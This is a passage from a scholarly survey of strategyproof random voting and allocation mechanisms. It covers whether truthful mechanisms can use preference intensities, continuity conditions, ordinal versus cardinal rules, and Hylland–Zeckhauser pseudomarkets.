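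Random dictatorship can be wasteful when intensities are taken into account. Suppose it picks each of two voters with probability 1/2. One voter values x, y and z at 10, 8 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 8 and 10. Each voter's expected value is 5, but electing y would give both of them 8. Gibbard used a general version of this example to show that any strategyproof and ex-ante efficient rule must be the dictatorship of a single voter.

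In Gibbard's theorem voters submit only rankings, so it leaves open whether a truthful rule could use utilities. Hylland settled much of this question in 1980 by showing that when voters report utilities, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that satisfies a weak unanimity condition. Unanimity conditions require, roughly, that an alternative wins if every voter likes it best. *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) restates Hylland's result, gives a new proof for voters who notice a difference between two utilities only if it exceeds some minimum size, and proves a version for the limit in which that minimum shrinks to zero.

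The cardinal theorems differ in the preferences they allow. According to Ehlers and colleagues, Hylland and Dutta's group both fix the scale by giving each voter's best alternative a utility of 1 and her worst 0, and both allow every ranking. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, note that Dutta's group assumed a unique favourite for each voter. For voters who may be indifferent between any alternatives, Hylland and Nandeibam (2013) each derived only *weak random dictatorships*, in which the chosen voter gets one of her favourites but may not decide which. Nandeibam did not fix the scale. All of these results need at least three alternatives, because majority voting between two is strategyproof and unanimous.

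Random dictatorship uses only each voter's favourite, so under these assumptions collecting utilities does not improve a truthful rule. Because the theorems do not assume continuity, they are the best evidence for the view when outcomes are lotteries.

They do not settle the matter for allocation, where Ann is indifferent between all the assignments that give her the same office. Gibbard showed that his theorem fails when voters may be indifferent, using a serial dictatorship in which a second voter chooses among the dictator's favourites. In the mechanism where Ann's reported gap determines who picks second, Ann always gets one of her favourite assignments, and her intensities help to determine which one. The mechanism is also ex-ante efficient, because Ann would lose from any change to her own office and, with her office fixed, the second picker would lose from any change to theirs. An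 allocation mechanism can therefore be efficient and truthful without being ordinal.

### Choosing from a menu of lotteries

Requiring non-bossiness as well as truthfulness does not stop a mechanism from using intensities either. Suppose Ann again gets whichever of two options is better according to her reported utilities, as with lotteries L and M earlier. The options are now office b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, and Ben and Cleo split the remaining probabilities equally. If Ann's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 8 and 0, the coin toss is worth 5 to her and she gets b. If they are 10, 2 and 0, she gets the coin toss.

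Like the earlier menu, this mechanism is strategyproof but not ordinal. It is also non-bossy, because Ben's and Cleo's lotteries change only if Ann's does.

The same construction works with any fixed menu. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2014), in *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal*, describe it for a compact and convex set of lotteries, from which one agent always gets her favorite. They add that her lottery then varies continuously with her utilities, but this is not true of every convex set. Adding all mixtures of the two options to Ann's menu gives a line segment, which is convex. Ann still prefers one end unless she is exactly indifferent, so her lottery jumps when her utilities cross that point. With a disc of lotteries instead, her choice moves smoothly along the edge.

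### From truthfulness and continuity to rankings

In *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms*, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2020) give a theory of when truthfulness does exclude such menus. In the 2016 working paper, they prove the results for one agent at a time, holding the other reports fixed. They allow any set of strict rankings, but the agent's possible utilities must include all positive utilities that fit a ranking in the set.

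Let v be Ann's list of utilities, f(v) the lottery she gets by reporting it, and v · f(w) the expected utility of the lottery she would get by reporting w instead. If the mechanism is strategyproof, no report is better for her than v, so her utility from telling the truth is

U(v) = v · f(v) = the maximum of v · f(w) over all reports w.

For each fixed w, v · f(w) is linear in v, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. In the example with two options, U(v) is the larger of v(b) and ½v(a) + ½v(c). Its graph has two flat pieces that meet in a crease, where Ann is indifferent between b and the coin toss.

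Wherever U is differentiable, its gradient is the lottery, because the slope of U in the direction of each office is Ann's probability of getting that office. For example, if she gets a with probability 1/2 and a becomes worth 0.01 more to her, her expected utility rises by 0.005. A convex function is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, which here includes the points on the crease.

Truthfulness alone makes Ann's lottery independent of the scale and shift of her utilities, except on a set of measure zero. If we multiply all her utilities by a positive number α and add β to each, she ranks lotteries as before, so truthfulness implies that she is indifferent between her old lottery and her new one. Her truthful utility changes from U(v) to αU(v) + β. Because the utilities and U are both stretched by the factor α, the slopes of U stay the same. These slopes are Ann's probabilities,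 so her lottery stays the same too.

A truthful mechanism can still depend on scale on the crease. Ann is indifferent there, so the mechanism can break the tie in any way without giving her a reason to lie. For example, it could give her b if v(a) − v(c) is more than 1, and the coin toss otherwise. She would then get b by reporting 2, 1 and 0 but the coin toss by reporting 1, ½ and 0, although both reports express the same preferences over lotteries. Ehlers and colleagues use a similar example to show that truthfulness does not make scale irrelevant everywhere.

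To exclude such exceptions, they assume *cone continuity*, which requires an agent's lottery to vary continuously with her utilities as long as her ranking stays the same. Every point on the crease is a limit of points off it, where scale has no effect, so by continuity scale has no effect on the crease either. The assumption also excludes the menu with two options, because Ann's lottery jumps at the crease however the mechanism breaks ties.

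Cone continuity still allows a mechanism to use intensities. Suppose the organiser already knows that Ann ranks the offices a, b, c, and let

θ = (v(b) − v(c)) / (v(a) − v(c)),

which is the position of b on a scale from 0 for c to 1 for a. In an example from the same paper, Ann gets a with probability 1/2 − θ²/4, b with probability θ/2, and c with the remaining probability. If she reports 10, 8 and 0, θ is 0.8 and her chances of a, b and c are 34%, 40% and 26%. If she reports 10, 2 and 0, θ is 0.2 and they are 49%, 10% and 41%. On the scale from 0 to 1, reporting θ′ when the truth is θ costs her (θ − θ′)²/4. Truth-telling is therefore best, and every value of θ brings a different lottery.

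A stronger assumption, *uniform* cone continuity, excludes this mechanism as well. Under ordinary continuity, how close two reports must be to guarantee similar lotteries can depend on the reports themselves. Uniform continuity requires that, for any desired closeness of lotteries, there is a single distance such that any two reports with the same ranking within that distance produce lotteries that close. If we divide the earlier reports 10, 8, 0 and 10, 2, 0 by 1,000, neither lottery changes, by the previous step, but the difference between the reports shrinks from 6 to 0.006. Dividing by larger numbers makes this difference as small as we like, so the lotteries must be as close together as we like. Since the lotteries never change, they must be equal. The same reasoning applies to any two reports with the same ranking, so every strategyproof and uniformly cone-continuous mechanism gives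 an agent a lottery that depends only on her ranking.

The theorem fails without truthfulness. For example, a mechanism that gives Ann b with probability v(b)/(1 + v(b)) and c otherwise is uniformly continuous and uses intensities, but she would gain by exaggerating how much she values b. With only two objects, the theorem holds without continuity, because everyone with the same ranking wants the highest possible chance of the better object, so the imitation argument applies again.

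In a vote all agents share one lottery, so we can extend the result to many voters by changing one report at a time. Allocation again requires non-bossiness, even if the mechanism is continuous. Suppose Ann picks an office first and Ben picks second with probability g/(1 + g), where g is the gap Ann reports between her utilities for her two best offices. This mechanism is strategyproof, and the other agents' lotteries vary continuously with Ann's report, but they depend on her intensities.

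Ehlers and colleagues extend their theorems to a weaker form of truthfulness, *Bayesian incentive compatibility*. It requires only that telling the truth is best for an agent on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' utilities and assuming that the others are truthful. Under the corresponding continuity conditions, an agent's average lottery does not depend on scale, or does not depend on intensities at all. Non-bossiness is unnecessary because the result concerns only each agent's own average lottery. Ehlers and colleagues state the result for all beliefs, but their formula for the value of a lie applies to beliefs that do not depend on the agent's own utilities.

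One application is to a vote that elects the alternative with the highest total utility. If a voter doubles all her reported utilities, her preferences over lotteries stay the same but her influence on the total grows, so her average lottery depends on scale. Ehlers and colleagues prove that this average is continuous if beliefs do not depend on the voter's own utilities and have a positive density everywhere. Their theorem then implies that the rule is not truthful, even in the Bayesian sense.

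### Three agents and ordinary continuity

Allocation mechanisms usually have to be efficient, and this requirement can partly replace uniform continuity. Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, consider three agents with strict preferences who each receive one of three objects by lottery. They prove that every ex-ante efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy mechanism that is continuous in their sense is ordinal.

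The continuity condition requires the whole random assignment to vary continuously with any one agent's utilities, normalised to sum to one, as long as that agent's ranking stays the same. The condition is not uniform, so the proof cannot rely on dividing two reports by ever larger numbers.

The proof first shows that scale and shift do not matter, as in the earlier theorem. It then uses efficiency for the case where two agents have the same preferences over lotteries. Suppose that Ann and Ben both value a, b and c at 10, 8 and 0, that Ann has some chance of getting a and some chance of getting c, and that Ben has some chance of getting b. Now suppose Ann's value for b rises slightly, to 8.1. By continuity, these chances all stay positive if the rise is small enough. Ann could then take one percentage point of b from Ben and give him 0.8 points of a and 0.2 points of c. Ben would break even,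 since 0.8 × 10 = 8, while Ann would give up 8 and receive 8.1. The trade would help Ann without hurting Ben, so the lotteries assigned after the rise are not efficient, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism is efficient.

So if either of them has a chance of getting b, each must have a lottery over a and b only, or over b and c only. These lotteries form a single line from a for certain, through b for certain, to c for certain. Of any two lotteries on the line, the one closer to the a end stochastically dominates the other, so everyone who ranks a above b above c prefers it, whatever her intensities. The imitation argument therefore works on these lotteries as it does on single objects. Heo and Manjunath extend this reasoning to agents who share a ranking but differ in intensity, and prove the remaining cases separately.

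The theorem would be false without non-bossiness. The mechanism in which Ben picks second with probability g/(1 + g) is strategyproof and continuous if we compute g from normalised utilities. It is also efficient, because two agents who share two objects either prefer different ones and each get their favourite, or prefer the same one and cannot both gain by trading.

It would also be false without efficiency. Let Ann choose from a disc of lotteries centred on equal chances of all three offices, and let Ben and Cleo split the remaining chances of each office equally. Ann's lottery then varies continuously with her utilities within each ranking of the offices, and the mechanism is strategyproof and non-bossy. It is inefficient because Ben and Cleo may both want to trade some of their chances with each other.

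Heo and Manjunath leave open whether the theorem holds for more than three agents, and they write that extending their proof does not seem tractable. They extend the three-agent result to preferences over lotteries that need not follow expected utility.

An ordinal mechanism of this kind must be unambiguously efficient in the sense of Heo and colleagues, because it gives the same random assignment for all utilities that fit the reported rankings. Random priority does not qualify, because it gives equal chances to three agents with the same ranking. So even if no truthful mechanism in this class can use intensities, intensities affect which mechanisms count as efficient.

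### Whether small errors should have small effects

The obvious objection to these theorems is that their conclusion depends more on continuity than on truthfulness. This objection is most convincing against uniform continuity. The reports (0.01, 0.008, 0) and (0.01, 0.002, 0) are numerically close, but they express the same preferences over lotteries as (10, 8, 0) and (10, 2, 0), which differ a great deal. If the scale of utilities has no meaning, we have no reason to require that the first two reports lead to similar lotteries. The result also no longer holds if we fix the scale. When a is always worth 1 and c is always worth 0, the mechanism based on θ is uniformly continuous, strategyproof and sensitive to intensities.

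Ehlers and colleagues reply that utilities are often measured in real units. The value of a public facility's location may depend on travel time, and the value of a production plan to a manager may be a profit in money. Someone whose values are all close to zero cares little about the outcome, yet a tiny mistake in her report could change the lottery drastically. Real units make the scale meaningful, but a mistake that matters little to her does not by itself justify the condition. In the θ mechanism, for example, an agent with values of 0.01, 0.008 and 0 who reports 0.01, 0.002 and 0 loses 0.0009 units of utility. The stronger concern is that her mistake may change the value of other people's lotteries much more than the value of her own.

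Heo and Manjunath defend their milder condition on similar grounds, arguing that small errors in stating utilities should not have large effects on the allocation. But ordinal mechanisms violate this principle too. Suppose Ann picks first in a serial dictatorship and values a at 5.01 and b at 5. If she understates her value for a by 0.02, she gets b instead, and the people after her may all get different offices. Heo and Manjunath point out that some such jumps are unavoidable. When two agents prefer different objects, efficiency requires giving each her favourite, however slight the preference, so the agents must swap if both preferences reverse. They therefore require continuity only for changes in utilities that leave the ranking the same.

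Small errors do not seem to matter more when they leave a ranking unchanged than when they change it. When Ann switches from b to the coin toss, she is almost indifferent between them, just as she is almost indifferent between a and b when her ranking changes. In both cases a small error leaves her only slightly worse off but may leave others much worse off. The principle would favour rankings if people reported them much more reliably than intensities, but that is an empirical claim that neither theorem establishes.

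The three-agent theorem is still harder to dismiss than the theorem about uniform continuity, because it does not depend on comparing utilities near zero and because it relies heavily on efficiency. The two-option menu uses intensities by changing the allocation discontinuously, but it is also inefficient when Ben and Cleo split the remainder. It therefore does not show that an efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy mechanism could use intensities if we gave up only continuity.

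## The view that truth should be best for every utility that fits the ranking

One defence of ordinal mechanisms is that organisers should ignore intensities, whether or not truthfulness requires it, because an SD-strategyproof mechanism stays truthful even when nobody knows much about how people choose between lotteries. The organiser may not know the agents' attitudes to risk. Ann may be sure that she prefers a to b and b to c, but unsure whether she would take b over a coin toss between a and c. She may also not maximise expected utility at all.

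SD-strategyproofness handles all three problems because it gives Ann no reason to lie as long as she never prefers a lottery to one that dominates it, however she chooses when neither dominates the other. But with a menu of b or the coin toss, she has to decide which she prefers, and she may be unable to.

This is an advantage of ordinal mechanisms, but it does not show that an organiser loses nothing by using only them.

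### When rankings are enough

Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, shows that an organiser whose goal depends only on rankings may still need more than rankings to achieve it. Suppose there is one agent and four outcomes, a, b, c and d, and the organiser knows that the agent has one of three rankings. If the ranking is a, d, b, c, the organiser wants a coin toss between a and d. If it is b, c, a, d, the organiser wants a coin toss between b and c. If it is a, b, c, d, either toss will do.

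Letting the agent choose between the two tosses achieves this goal. An ordinal mechanism can't, because it has to give the same toss to every agent who reports the ranking a, b, c, d. With utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 0, an agent with this ranking prefers the toss between b and c, which is worth 8.5 against 5. With utilities of 10, 2, 1 and 0, the agent prefers the toss between a and d, which is worth 5 against 1.5. Whichever toss the mechanism gives, some agents with this ranking gain by reporting a different ranking.

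Carroll therefore looks for conditions under which an ordinal mechanism can achieve a goal if any mechanism can achieve it whatever the agents' utilities. This holds if the goal allows only one lottery for each profile of rankings, or only deterministic outcomes. The question is harder when the goal leaves the organiser a choice of lotteries, as SD-efficiency with equal treatment of equals does.

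Carroll assumes that each agent knows her own ranking but that her utilities may depend on what others know. For example, Ann may be sure that she prefers office a to b to c, but how strongly she prefers a to b may depend on how noisy b is, which Ben knows because he used to work there. Truthfulness means that telling the truth is best for each agent whatever information the others have, provided that they are truthful too. Carroll proves that rankings are enough if there are at least two agents, nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, the set of acceptable lotteries is closed, and the organiser wants to succeed under every such form of interdependence.

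The proof is easiest to follow with two agents and three outcomes. Suppose that a change in Ben's information changes his utilities from u to u + w, where w is too small to alter his ranking, and changes the lottery from M to M′. Truthfulness requires

u · M ≥ u · M′ and (u + w) · M′ ≥ (u + w) · M,

and adding the two gives w · (M′ − M) ≥ 0. A change in Ann's information can impose the same condition with the same w. Because each agent's utilities may depend on the other's information, we can combine two such changes into a step that starts and ends at any utilities we like, as long as the rankings stay the same. We can then build three chains of steps with the same start and the same end, using three different vectors w that sum to zero. If D is the total change in the lottery, each chain gives w · D ≥ 0. The three left-hand sides sum to zero, so each must equal zero, and for suitable vectors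 this is possible only if D is zero.

The lottery is therefore the same at both extremes of the utilities that fit the ranking. Suppose first that an agent's best, middle and worst outcomes are worth 1, ε and 0, where ε is tiny. Then no lie can raise her chance of the best outcome by more than about ε. If the outcomes are instead worth 1, 1 − ε and 0, no lie can raise her chance of getting one of the best two by more than about ε. Letting ε shrink to zero gives stochastic dominance, and the limiting lottery is still acceptable because the set is closed.

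The result holds even if the interdependence is arbitrarily small compared with the gaps between utilities, which makes the assumption easier to accept. People who are unsure of their own tastes will usually learn something from what others know. Carroll's condition also seems more natural than uniform cone continuity. He points out that if uniform cone continuity also applied to reports with different rankings, only constant mechanisms would satisfy it.

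The assumption of strict preferences is more limiting. The proof requires a w that separates any two outcomes without changing anyone's ranking. In allocation, Ann is indifferent between two assignments that give her the same office, so any w that separates them breaks a tie in her ranking. The theorem therefore applies to voting but not to allocation, and Carroll gives a counterexample with ties. One agent chooses between two lotteries that the other two agents like equally, so those two have no reason to misreport information that would affect the choice.

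To cover allocation, Carroll also requires the mechanism to work for agents who do not maximise expected utility. Adding *quadratic rank-dependent* preferences, which distort probabilities according to how good the outcomes are, is enough. In the extreme case, a chance p of the worst outcome gets weight p² and a chance p of the best gets 2p − p². For p = 1%, these weights are 0.01% and 1.99%. An agent who is 99% sure of a middling outcome judges the remaining 1% almost entirely by its chance of giving her something better. Moving the middling outcome up or down her ranking tests each of the cumulative chances in the definition of stochastic dominance.

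This version allows ties, but it still needs interdependence and requires truth-telling to be best under any beliefs about other agents' information. It extends Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility beyond ordinal mechanisms. With four or more agents, no mechanism can meet their efficiency and fairness conditions for all the preferences Carroll allows.

### Truthfulness for some utilities

An organiser may not need truth-telling to be best for every utility function. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies voting rules that collect rankings. In the paper, a rule is *U-strategyproof* if no voter whose utility function belongs to a given set U can gain by lying. This condition is SD-strategyproofness when U contains every utility function without ties, and it becomes weaker as U shrinks.

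Drawing a ballot at random and electing its top choice is SD-strategyproof, but it can elect an alternative that only one voter likes. Lederer modifies this rule so that an alternative is certain to win if all but at most k voters rank it first. Suppose k is 1 and there are five voters. Three rank x first, one ranks z first, and the fifth, Ann, ranks y first, x second and z last. If Ann votes truthfully, the rule draws a ballot, and x, y and z win with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If she ranks x first instead, four voters agree and x is certain to win.

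| Ann's utilities for y, x, z | Truth | Ranking x first |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.8 | 2 |

The rule is truthful for the first two utility functions but not for the third. In general, it is truthful exactly when the gap between a voter's best and second-best alternatives is at least k times the gap between her second-best and worst. This condition is hard to meet when k is large. Another of Lederer's rules elects any alternative that a majority ranks first, and otherwise draws at random from the alternatives that somebody ranks first. For any number of voters, this rule is truthful if the gap between a voter's best and second-best alternatives is at least the sum of the gaps between her second-best alternative and each one below it.

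Other impossibilities hold however small U is. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. Lederer proved that when there are at least four alternatives and at least five voters, but not six or eight, no truthful rule always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. This is true even if U contains only one utility function and its renamings.

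If three voters have the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, there is no Condorcet winner, but each voter can make her second choice the Condorcet winner by swapping her top two. For truth to be best, the lottery must therefore give each voter an expected utility of at least u₂, the utility of her second choice. Each alternative is first for one voter, second for another and third for the last, so the voters' expected utilities add up to u₁ + u₂ + u₃. Hence u₁ + u₂ + u₃ ≥ 3u₂, or u₁ − u₂ ≥ u₂ − u₃. A similar example with five voters gives the opposite inequality. With three alternatives, both inequalities hold if the gaps between utilities are equal, as with 2, 1 and 0, and then electing the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, drawing from all three alternatives is truthful. With four or more alternatives, the second inequality concerns the second-worst alternative instead of the second-best,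 and no utility function satisfies both.

Requiring truthfulness to be best even for voters who are nearly indifferent between their two favourites also limits how strongly a rule can favour popular alternatives. Suppose U includes all the renamings of a utility function whose top gap is at most ε/2 times the next gap. Lederer shows that no ex-post efficient and U-strategyproof rule can then guarantee a winning chance above s + ε to an alternative that a share s of voters rank first. For ε = 0.1, utilities of 10, 9.6 and 0 meet this condition, so no such rule can guarantee more than a 70% chance to an alternative that 60% of voters rank first.

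In allocation, Mennle and Seuken's *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) uses a single number r, between 0 and 1, to choose the set of utilities. It first shifts each agent's utilities so that her worst object is worth 0. Partial strategyproofness then requires truth-telling to be best for everyone who values each object at no more than r times the next better one. With r = 0.5, this includes someone with utilities of 10, 2 and 0 but not someone with 10, 8 and 0. With r = 1 it includes everyone, which gives full strategyproofness. As r approaches 0, the condition covers only agents who would accept any loss further down their list for a slightly better chance of something higher up. Mennle and Seuken's *Hybrid Mechanisms* (2013) describes the utilities allowed for each ranking as a cone that stays away from every point of indifference between two objects.

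Suppose Ann and Cleo rank the offices a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, c, a. If Ann is truthful, the probabilistic serial mechanism gives her a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If she swaps a and b on her list, the probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If c is worth 0 to her, she gains by lying exactly when b is worth more than 75% as much as a. If she values a, b and c at 10, 8 and 0, the lie raises her expected utility from about 6.3 to 6.5. If she values them at 10, 2 and 0, the lie lowers it from about 5.3 to 3.5.

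The swap affects her chance of c, the object below the pair, which violates the part of strategyproofness that Mennle and Seuken call *lower invariance*. The mechanism satisfies the other two parts, and dropping lower invariance alone produces partial strategyproofness. Mennle and Seuken also showed that dropping either of the other parts instead does not lead to appealing new mechanisms, so dropping lower invariance seems to be the natural way to weaken strategyproofness in allocation.

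### Truth that is best on average

*Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* also weakens SD-strategyproofness, by averaging over the other agents' reports while still covering every utility function that fits the ranking. A mechanism satisfies it if, given an agent's beliefs about the others' rankings, her average lottery from telling the truth dominates her average lottery from any lie.

Dasgupta and Mishra (2021), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, show that if all rankings are equally likely, a mechanism achieves this whenever it is neutral and moving an object up one place on a list never lowers the agent's chance of getting it or raises her chance of getting the object it overtakes. The probabilistic serial mechanism meets both conditions. With three agents, it gives an agent, on average, about a 66% chance of the office she lists first, 24% of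 the second and 11% of the third. Because the mechanism is neutral, these percentages are the same whatever order she lists the offices in. Her list only determines which percentage applies to which office, so listing them in their true order is best for her under every utility that fits her ranking.

The result depends on beliefs that treat all objects alike, which is unrealistic if everyone knows that one school or office is popular. Dasgupta and Mishra therefore require truthfulness under every belief close to some starting belief, with each agent still believing that the others' rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. They conclude that any mechanism that meets this requirement and has the monotonicity property just described must be fully strategyproof, and that with four or more agents, no mechanism can meet the requirement and also satisfy SD-efficiency and equal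 treatment of equals.

Their proof needs a further condition, for example that swapping Ben's and Cleo's rankings never changes Ann's lottery. Without it, a mechanism could let Ann gain by lying when Ben has one ranking and Cleo another, but make her lose equally from the same lie when their rankings are swapped. Every belief of this kind makes the two cases equally likely, so the gain and loss cancel. Most familiar mechanisms, including probabilistic serial and random priority, satisfy the condition. For mechanisms that do, averaging over the others' reports avoids Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility only if the organiser knows the agents' beliefs exactly.

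### Efficiency for every fitting utility

If an organiser's ignorance of intensities is a reason to demand truthfulness for every utility that fits the ranking, it seems an equally good reason to demand efficiency for all of them. Most of the ordinal literature requires only SD-efficiency, which is weaker. Heo and colleagues show that the stricter condition, unambiguous efficiency, holds exactly when any other random assignment would give at least one agent a different lottery that her present one dominates.

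Two agents can then share at most two objects. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank a, b, c, and each has some chance of all three. Ann could give Ben small chances of a and c in return for an equal total chance of b. Neither agent's new lottery is dominated by the old one, so for some utilities both gain from the trade. If they ranked two of the shared objects differently, they could both gain by trading chances of those two.

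Equal treatment of equals therefore conflicts with this kind of efficiency once three agents have the same ranking, and the loss of utility can be large. Heo and colleagues consider n agents who share a ranking and so get equal chances of every object. One agent values the second-best object almost as much as the best, and the others value everything below the best at almost nothing. With ten agents and utilities between 0 and 1, trade could raise that agent's expected utility from about 0.2 to almost 1 without making anyone else worse off.

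Heo and colleagues also determine which mechanisms remain if we add strategyproofness, non-bossiness, neutrality and *bounded invariance*. Bounded invariance means that when an agent reorders the objects below a on their list, no one's chance of getting a changes. In these mechanisms, a single agent or a pair moves at each step. A single agent takes the best lottery available from what is left. A pair tosses a possibly weighted coin to decide who picks first. A pair can move only when no object is partly assigned, and who moves next can depend on who has already moved and on how many objects earlier agents share.

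With three agents, bounded invariance follows from the other conditions, and the mechanisms are serial dictatorships in which two agents next to each other in the order may toss a coin for their places. For example, Ann picks first, and Ben and Cleo toss a coin for second place. By Heo and Manjunath's theorem on three agents, collecting utilities would add no mechanisms to this list if the mechanism also had to be continuous in their sense. Requiring robustness in both truthfulness and efficiency thus allows little of the randomisation that fairness needs.

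### Lotteries without expected utility

In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan drop expected utility from the definitions of efficiency and fairness as well. For much of the paper, they describe preferences by a function φ(p, q) that is positive when an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q. The function is linear in each lottery, and φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

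Another special case is *pairwise comparison*, in which an agent prefers p to q if p is more likely to yield the better object when she draws once from each. Her ranking of the objects then settles every comparison of lotteries, so an organiser needs to ask only for the ranking. These preferences always respect stochastic dominance, but they can form a cycle. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) gives an example in which an agent ranks the objects a, b, c, d and compares three lotteries: c for certain; a with probability 0.4 and d otherwise; and b with probability 0.6 and d otherwise. The first beats the second with probability 0.6, and the third beats the first with probability 0.6. The second beats the third with probability 0.4 and loses to it with probability 0.36.

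With expected utility, an efficient and envy-free random assignment always exists. Becker and colleagues prove that one may not exist in their broader model. In their example, two agents rank the objects a, b, c in that order and use pairwise comparison. The third prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c. Every envy-free assignment is then inefficient. The conflict disappears if each agent's preferences over the objects themselves are transitive. Even without transitivity, efficient assignments can make envy as small as we like.

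Efficiency and envy-freeness are therefore compatible under pairwise comparison when agents have ordinary rankings, but the familiar mechanisms do not achieve both. Random priority can be inefficient in this sense with four agents and can create envy with seven. The probabilistic serial mechanism is envy-free but often inefficient. In simulations by Morawski (2022), reported by Becker and colleagues, every agent preferred the same alternative to the mechanism's assignment in more than a quarter of profiles with four agents and in over 90% with seven.

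It is not known whether truthfulness can be added. Random priority is truthful under pairwise comparison because it is SD-strategyproof, but probabilistic serial is not truthful with five or more agents. Becker and colleagues conjecture that no ordinal mechanism for strict rankings is truthful and efficient under pairwise comparison and treats equals equally. Brandt lists a proved counterpart for voting. With four or more alternatives and three, five, or at least seven voters, no rule that treats voters and alternatives symmetrically is both truthful and efficient in this sense, even with strict rankings. Drawing a ballot at random satisfies the corresponding SD conditions, so the conflict comes from the stronger efficiency requirement of pairwise comparison. Its weaker truthfulness requirement does not remove the conflict.

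### Whether the demand is too strong

Requiring truth-telling to be best for every utility function that fits the ranking can rule out a good mechanism because of utilities that no agent has. Lederer argues that voters are unlikely to assign similar utilities to very different alternatives, so protecting voters who do may benefit nobody. In Ann's case, the probabilistic serial mechanism fails SD-strategyproofness only because she could gain by lying if she valued b more than three quarters as much as a. If no agent has such utilities, rejecting the mechanism for this failure gives up SD-efficiency without preventing any manipulation.

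Supporters of this view reply that an organiser would have to know which utilities to leave out, and one who collects only rankings usually lacks this information. The excluded agents are nearly indifferent between two objects. Such agents may be rare when voters choose between very different parties, but they are common when two flats are on the same street or two offices share a corridor. Their gains from lying need not be small either, because an agent who barely cares which of two objects she gets may care a great deal about avoiding a third. If Ann's utilities are 10, 9.9 and 0, her lie raises her expected utility from about 6.7 to 7.5 by reducing her chance of getting c.

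This reply is convincing when the organiser knows little about the agents, but it does not always justify requiring truth to be best for every utility that fits the ranking. Carroll's theorem assumes that a mechanism must work for every pattern of interdependence, and an organiser with good evidence about the agents' utilities need not require this. With a bound such as r, the organiser can also say which agents can safely be truthful, which is more useful than saying only that the mechanism is manipulable. The argument for rankings is even weaker if the organiser cares about the intensity of preferences for its own sake. Carroll's theorem covers only goals that depend on rankings, and he grants that someone who wants to maximise total utility should ask for utilities.

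## The view that intensities are worth collecting

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all rank office a above office b above office c, and each values a at 1 and c at 0. Ann values b at 0.8, while Ben and Cleo value it at 0.2. An ordinal mechanism that treats equals equally gives all three the same chance of each office, so their expected utilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. If Ann instead takes b and the other two toss a coin for a and c, the expected utilities rise to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5.

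All three people gain from the second assignment, so we can prefer it without comparing one person's utility with another's. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, used nearly the same numbers to argue that organisers should collect utilities. Getting people to report them honestly is difficult. By Zhou's theorem, no strategyproof mechanism can find every such improvement and also treat equals equally, so people who favour collecting utilities accept a weaker form of truthfulness.

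### A market with artificial money

Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed what they called a *pseudomarket*. Each agent reports a utility for every object and receives a budget of 1 in artificial money, which has no other use. Every object has a price, and a 40% chance of getting it costs 40% of that price. The mechanism then buys each agent the lottery with the highest expected utility that her budget covers, or the cheapest such lottery if several are equally good. The prices are in *equilibrium* if agents' chances of getting each object add up to one. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist and that at least one object can be free.

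In the opening example, prices of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c are in equilibrium. A budget of 1 buys either b for certain or an even chance of a or c. Ann values b at 0.8 and the even chance at 0.5, so she buys b. Ben and Cleo value b at 0.2 and the even chance at 0.5, so they each buy the even chance. The mechanism then holds a lottery that gives everyone the chances they bought. A coin toss between Ben and Cleo is enough here, and a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that a suitable lottery exists in general.

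Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each agent could have bought anyone else's lottery, and none envies another. The assignment is also ex-ante efficient. Suppose another assignment made some agent better off and nobody worse off. That agent could not have afforded her new lottery, so it costs more than her old one. Nobody else's new lottery costs less than their old one, because the mechanism had already bought each agent the cheapest lottery at least as good as the old one. The new assignment would cost more in total, which is impossible because both assignments distribute one unit of each object. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* points out that without expected utility, a pseudomarket with equal budgets is still envy-free but may be inefficient.

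Hylland and Zeckhauser also work through a case with 21 people and seven places in each of three positions, A, B and C. A full budget buys a 70% chance of A or an 87.5% chance of B, and C is free. Six people prefer A to B and B to C. Five of them buy chances of A, but the sixth, who values B at 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, buys chances of B. The three people who like C best get it for certain.

Equilibrium prices need not be unique. In the opening example, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 are also equilibrium prices. Ann then buys a 25% chance of a and a 75% chance of b, which is worth 0.85 to her. Ben and Cleo each get a, b and c with probabilities 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%, which is worth 0.4 to each of them. Both equilibria are efficient and envy-free, but in the second Ann gets the whole gain over equal chances, and total utility is 1.65 instead of 1.8. Fisher (2018), in *Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal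 and Ordinal Preferences*, also finds that pseudomarkets need not maximise total utility, even when everyone is honest.

### How one agent can move the prices

If prices were fixed, each agent would do best by reporting truthfully, because the mechanism would buy her favourite lottery from a menu she could not change. But in a small market, her report also affects the prices. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example in which b is worth 0.9 to Ann, 0.6 to Ben and 0.1 to Cleo, while a and c are still worth 1 and 0.

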